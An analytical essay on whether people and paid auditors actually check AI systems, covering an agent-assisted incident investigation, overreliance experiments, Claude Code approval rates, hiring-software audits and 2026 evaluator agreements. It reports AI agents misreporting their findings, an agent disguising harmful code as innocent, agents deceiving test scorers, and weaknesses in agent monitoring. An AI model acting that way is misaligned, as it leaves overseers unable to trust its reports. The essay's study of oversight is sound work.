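Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The researchers describe several mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The researchers tried to check the work by hand, but excerpts were hard to understand without a lot of context, so they often had to accept what the agents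 told them.

The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents involved in the break-in were running GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

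This bias affects how far readers can trust their reassuring findings. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer of their test. That conclusion came from a software search of the records, which would have found too few such cases if the software tended to classify deception as innocent.

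Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in six days without the agents. The investigation didn't cover several important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At the same daily rate, 20 working days would use about $1.3 million of computing.

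## Whether people check when checking is cheap

The investigators at OpenAI had set aside six days to read records. Most users have other work to do, and even a one-minute check interrupts it. The arguments for easier checks and for disclosure both depend on enough people checking despite the interruption.

### Mazes with the answer drawn in

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people catch more of an AI system's mistakes when the mistakes are easier to see. Across five experiments, the researchers paid 731 people online to find the way out of mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, with an error rate that was usually one in five. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that a participant accepted.

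In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so participants could check the answer by following the path. Highlighting the path made no difference in small mazes, because people could easily solve those themselves, and no clear difference in medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance by an estimated 1.74, with a 95% chance that the true figure was between 0.89 and 2.76. These numbers appear to be log-odds. If so, someone who would have accepted half of the wrong suggestions without the highlighted path would accept about 15% of them with it.

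The form of the explanation mattered as well as its content. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the line but helped no more than giving no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer, though 15 people are too few to show that the true rate is zero.

People also checked more when correct answers paid more. In an experiment with 114 participants, raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents lowered over-reliance by 0.93. If that figure is a change in log-odds, someone who had accepted half of the wrong suggestions would instead accept 28%.

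Earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect this was because checking the explanations took as much effort as doing the task, for example when people had to read a long argument about a short passage. Their own results fit this, but they didn't rerun the earlier experiments to test it. Another team had reduced over-reliance with measures such as making people wait for the explanation, but its participants also rejected more of the AI's correct answers.

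The maze task was close to ideal for checking because the AI made mistakes often, anyone could recognise one, and the participants had nothing else to do. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract encounters fewer mistakes, and they are harder to recognise than a path that runs through a wall.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked the user's permission before it ran a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approved without reading. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, a research company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17%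 when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier decides which commands to block, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to only 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But Anthropic also found that 62% of real users had at some point switched the requests off, either entirely or for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

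Ignoring the requests may be sensible. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each takes ten seconds. A user then spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command, which is worthwhile only if the damage would be worse than losing three hours. Users were much more willing to reject plans, in which Claude Code sets out what it intends to do, and turned down 39% of them. A single plan can cover many commands, and users often have their own ideas about how to do a job, so many of these rejections probably had nothing to do with safety.

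The trusters in Bashir and colleagues' model check less after good experiences but never stop. The testers' results look similar: their success rate fell by about two-thirds but not to zero. But tiredness could explain the fall as well as trust could, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". The difference matters because a truster returns to constant checking after a bad experience, whereas a tired user may not notice the bad experience.

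An earlier Anthropic study followed users over a longer period. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they interrupted more during complex tasks. This supports the prediction better than the evidence from the testers does, because people with good experience of the agent checked fewer steps but kept watching. However, experienced users may have interrupted more partly because users who no longer get permission requests can object only by interrupting. People who found the agent unreliable may also have left long before their 750th session.

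If every user checked in every round, even the testers' low success rate of 13.6% would be well above the roughly 2.4% needed to deter a developer in that game. But in the game, an unsafe system's fault appears in every round. If a dangerous command appears in only one round in 100, the chance of catching it falls to about 0.14% per round, and the developer does better by cutting corners. Real users may also reject a bad command and keep using the system, which doesn't penalize the developer.

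Auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do, but Anthropic runs it, so a user who relies on it is trusting Anthropic to check its own agent.

### More code than people can review

Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a product. They are paid to do it and know what to look for, so they should be harder to discourage from checking than ordinary users.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each programmer produced about 1.8 times as many changes as before. If the 68% applies to the same period, people were reviewing almost 40% more changes per programmer than before, but the number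 that no person reviewed had risen about fivefold.

The reviews that people still did were not obviously careless. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The number of changes that programmers later reversed rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, but the total number of changes rose by more, so there was no sign that quality had collapsed. However, reversals only reflect faults that somebody noticed, and fewer people were looking for them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a similar split in other research: many AI-written changes got no review, but an analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

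AI reviewers reduce the effort each review takes, but that may not be enough to keep up with the amount of code to review. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), programmers who used AI reviewers had no less difficulty with the volume and pace of work than those who didn't. The survey can't show that the tools failed to help, since the programmers with the most to review may have been the most likely to adopt them. But AI also makes it easier to produce things that need checking, and at the company surveyed, production grew faster than human review.

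### Published audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was supposed to let job applicants check employers' software for free. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor to check it every year, and must post the results on its website. The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 35/50, or 0.7. By an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

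For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from only 18 employers, or 5%, and notices from 13 telling applicants about the software.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers software only if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it uses software in any of these ways. A company can say that its recruiters' opinions count for more than the software's score, and an outsider can't tell whether they do. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer is breaking the law, is exempt, or has no such software, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

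Job applicants can't assume the worst about an employer that publishes nothing, because they don't know which employers have anything to publish.

Employers with bad results had a good reason not to publish them. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But people in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and the employer pays it only if the city acts.

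The city waited for complaints, but applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, so they were unlikely to complain. More than a year after the law took effect, the city had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. State auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

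The documents were public and free, so the cost of access can't explain the difference. According to the Comptroller, the department's staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the recommendations. Since then it has gained money, staff and a research division, and it now treats algorithmic decision-making as a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

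### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had more success with a simpler signal. In 1998 it began requiring restaurants to display a card with the letter grade from their hygiene inspection, and inspection scores rose by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue hadn't depended on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A raised revenue by about 5%.

The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had also cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader dispute this in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit southern California in the years before the grades, so admissions were likely to fall whatever the county did. Admissions also fell sharply in 1998 in other southern counties, which hadn't changed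 their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to these counties, they found the same apparent effect.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they report that the fall is clear only against the centre and north of the state, and is statistically insignificant against the rest of the south. The southern counties are the better comparison because they went through the same outbreak. The 20% figure is therefore unreliable, though the grades may still have affected health. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their improved methods could miss even a substantial effect.

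The rise in inspection scores is also open to doubt, because inspectors may have become more generous once a grade affected a restaurant's income. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence of growing leniency, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The change in revenue is harder to dismiss. Diners evidently read the cards and acted on them, even if the cards were not always accurate.

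### Why diners looked and applicants didn't

Diners see a restaurant's hygiene grade at the door, just before they decide whether to eat there. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, suggests that this timing matters. In the study, showing hygiene scores on Yelp, where people choose restaurants, reduced the intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, although the city used the same threshold for the alert as for a low score. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

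Good timing isn't enough by itself. Claude Code's permission requests appeared at the moment of decision, but they nearly always concerned something harmless, so users learned to click through them. By contrast, a warning shown only for the worst restaurants is worth reading because it is rare.

Diners can also compare an A with a B in a second. Job applicants in New York first had to find each employer's audit, and the city kept no central collection. Employers put the audits in page footers, lists of frequently asked questions and downloadable files, among diversity statements and privacy notices. Even among the documents that the trained students took for audits, only 31% were audits. *Null Compliance* judged that none of the published audits explained its figures well enough to guide an applicant. Someone applying for 50 jobs could spend 25 hours searching and, at the rate in the study,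 find two or three audits.

A job applicant who sees a low impact ratio would have little use for it, because she may need the job. Employers must tell her that she can ask for a different selection process, but they generally don't have to provide one. A diner who sees a C grade, by contrast, can go to another restaurant. People who choose their own chatbot are more like the diner, since they can switch to a competitor, while employees whose company chose it for them are more like the applicant.

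A restaurant's grade card is easy to read because a paid inspector has already visited the kitchen, applied the same standard used for every restaurant, and reduced the result to a letter. The safety documents that California's SB 53 requires are closer to New York's hiring audits, because each developer posts its own, largely in its own terms, and no official has to turn them into a grade. Companies that buy AI systems for thousands of employees could afford to pay someone to read these documents, and they can switch to another supplier. Individual users would need a regulator, a newspaper or a consumer group to read them on their behalf, and New York's experience shows that a paid reader can still miss most of what is there.

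## Whether auditors report what they find when the developer pays or controls access

An auditor paid by the company she examines has a reason to overlook faults, because the company may hire somebody else next year if she reports something serious. She can also undercut her rivals by doing less work, so a low price for an audit doesn't prove that checking has become cheap.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

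Some of the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire auditors, who visit in three seasons, measure emissions and report to the state's regulator. An auditor who files false reports can lose certification, and an audit firm can't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements should have cost, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Some auditors were presumably making up readings. The regulator didn't trust the reports and barely looked at them.

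Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the regulator's help. Half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, with a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit. Each reading also had a 20% chance of a "back-check", in which independent engineers arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

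The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the plants that paid their own auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, often only just below it, where they would attract little attention. Under the new arrangement, the share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditor's work under each, so it came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

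The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately. This is a problem for applying the scheme to AI, because some parts are much easier to copy than others. A government could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, but back-checks are harder because they need a measurement that somebody else can repeat. A second team could rerun an automated test if the developer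 kept the same version of the model, but it could hardly repeat two months of interviews and reading logs.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study what a government should pay private regulators for. These regulators do much the same job as auditors. In the model, the government licenses them, and every AI company must have one. A good regulator detects unsafe development 60% of the time and a bad one never does, but the good one spends 1 unit more on staff and tools.

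The government has 1.2 units to spend per company but can't tell good regulators from bad ones. If it pays every regulator 1.2, a good one keeps 0.2 and a bad one keeps 1.2, so regulators have no reason to be good.

It could instead offer the regulator a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company, or pay 1.2 in advance and take the money back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct. Bova and colleagues call the second option a vigilant incentive.

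| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, bad regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, bad regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies see how good their regulator is before they decide how to behave. A good regulator scares them into building safely, so she catches nobody and loses the 1 unit she spent. A bad regulator also catches nobody, but she has spent nothing. In the simulations, regulators learned to stop investing, and companies behaved as they would have without regulators.

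The bounty in these simulations was also too small. Even if every company were unsafe, a good regulator would earn only 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 on average, less than the 1 unit that good work costs. A bounty above 1.67 would cover the cost in that case, but it wouldn't solve the main problem, because she would still lose 1 unit once companies reacted to her. Hiding her effort from companies might help. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, where developers chose without first seeing whether their regulator would enforce the rules, a reward for catching violators kept some regulators working.

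The vigilant incentive, which makes regulators return their payment if they miss unsafe work, works better when companies react to how good their regulator is. Suppose the payment is 1.2 and good regulation costs an extra 1. A good regulator then deters unsafe work and keeps 0.2, while a bad one misses it and keeps nothing. Any payment above 1 is enough to make good regulation more profitable than bad. But if companies become safe whichever regulator they have, a bad regulator has no unsafe work to miss and keeps 1.2, while a good one still keeps 0.2. Regulators may then get careless, and unsafe work can return.

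The government must also find out what its regulators missed, which is harder. In the model, it always does. If it discovered only one missed violation in five, a bad regulator would usually keep her payment, and the payment would have to exceed 5 instead of 1 to make good work worthwhile. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to monitor AI companies independently. Private regulators may reduce how much checking a government does, but it must still do enough to catch the bad regulators.

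Bova and colleagues also warn against rating auditors by how many faults they find. A reputation for finding faults would win auditors future work, so it would tempt them to exaggerate, as a bounty would. If the payments Bova and colleagues favour are too generous, regulators may slow down companies whose work carries little risk. The main simulations assume a 60% chance that an unsafe company causes a disaster. If the true risk is much lower, there is less to gain from deterring unsafe work.

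### The comparison with credit ratings

Companies in these simulations can't shop around for a lenient regulator, as they could in a real market. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects AI developers to shop around. He compares AI auditors to the agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies for these ratings and could go to another agency if one refused to give a package the top rating. A strict agency lost business immediately. Penalties for lax ratings came only years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

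Scholl concludes that auditors would apply the minimum rules the government set and compete on speed and cost. The cheap audits in Gujarat fit this prediction. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

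An audit firm can have a financial reason to keep quiet about a serious fault. Suppose reporting the fault would lose the firm a client worth $5 million in future profits. If the firm keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the fault comes to light and costs it $20 million in fines and lost business. Its expected loss is then $2 million, compared with $5 million if it reports the fault. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 25% for reporting to be the less expensive choice.

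Supporters of licensed verification organisations hope to change auditors' incentives by threatening to revoke the licence of an auditor that fails. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, wants the government to set standards and independent organisations to test against them. He argues that this would "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a similar market, in which competition would push private regulators to find better and cheaper tests, and the regulators could penalise developers.

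The threat of losing a licence resembles the vigilant incentive, because an auditor keeps its income unless it misses something. Scholl doubts the penalties would be severe enough. He notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain, and that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. If there were only a few licensed AI auditors, a government would find it similarly hard to close one.

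Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for auditors, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. I think the Gujarat experiment is a partial answer to this objection, because auditors there couldn't compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate. An accuracy bonus wouldn't necessarily reward inventing a new test, so a government might have to pay for that research separately. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers to hire their own verification organisations, a practice that Duflo and colleagues removed in the Gujarat experiment.

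### The agreements of autumn 2026

More than 100 people, including Freedman and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. The letter calls for several independent evaluators at each company, who would have the same access as a highly privileged employee and full control over what they write. It also asks companies to let evaluators speak directly to the board, and to protect them from lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unflattering conclusions.

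Anthropic announced its arrangements in October and OpenAI followed in November. Anthropic has three tiers of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. METR is in the highest tier, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. SecureBio is using its access to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators must be independent of Anthropic and cannot, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

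OpenAI made separate agreements with four organisations, whose terms Mowshowitz quotes at length. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire, a research company, is analysing the internal activity of models during training.

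| Arrangement | Access | Talks with staff | Publication | Redaction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | Equivalent to highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data of customers and other third parties | Candid and one-on-one | Evaluator has full editorial control | Time-limited, and only for intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety | Nothing that depends on the findings |
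| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval | Unclear | No funding from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | Unclear | No approval needed | Evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | No funding from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories; METR can challenge redactions publicly | No fee; METR has received access and tokens |
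| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; Apollo can ask for others | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Fee unclear; OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
| OpenAI and METR | Versions of the model and records from one training run | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No fee; METR has received access and tokens |
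| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's tests and safety documents | Pre-approved researchers | No results about internal-only models | Unclear | Fee unclear; OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal activity of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish what it learns | Unclear | Unclear |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the letter's conditions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish without prior approval. Under those conditions, a company could withhold only the sensitive data of customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture. If a change in architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR would have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

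Someone familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters had reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Another source said Anthropic had since become more open. Letting METR say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction is a reasonable compromise, because readers will know that the evaluator thinks the missing material should be there, even though they can't see it.

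SecureBio's position is weaker. If Anthropic can block its report, a favourable report is poor evidence, because an unfavourable one might never have been published. Anthropic has announced that the review is under way, so a long silence would at least look suspicious. It has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though Apollo can explain how the removal affects the report. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might say that a manager ignored her spoken warning about a model. If no record exists and OpenAI refuses to confirm her account, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused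 but can't publish the account itself.

Transluce can't tell the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The letter calls for several evaluators with different expertise, and OpenAI does better on this than Anthropic, where only METR has the highest level of access so far.

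### What the critics say, and who can afford to offend a developer

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive, so an employee with a complaint about her manager might reasonably decide not to report it.

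OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That option is more useful to an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for than to one trying to find an employee whose warning nobody mentioned.

Mother Jones argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the terms inadequate. He says the stated grounds for firing them involved improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration,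 which could make current staff more cautious with evaluators. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

Goodfire's independence is also questionable. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but outsiders should probably treat it as help for the developer rather than an audit.

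Even under Anthropic's more generous terms, METR has a lot to cover. According to UA.News, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of procedure behind them. Krell's company sells security services, but six people can't read everything that a large AI developer produces.

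METR is more financially independent than an auditor who lives on fees. It takes no fees for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. METR could therefore survive without any one developer's goodwill. But it couldn't replace its access to Anthropic, which only Anthropic can grant. The free tokens matter less, since METR could pay for some of those itself.

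So far, METR has been willing to criticise companies that give it access. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey the company relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later. In October, METR also published vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

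These cases show that an evaluator can issue a harsh report without losing access, but not how often evaluators soften or omit findings. In Gujarat, the researchers learned how often auditors did this only by sending a second team to measure the same chimneys.
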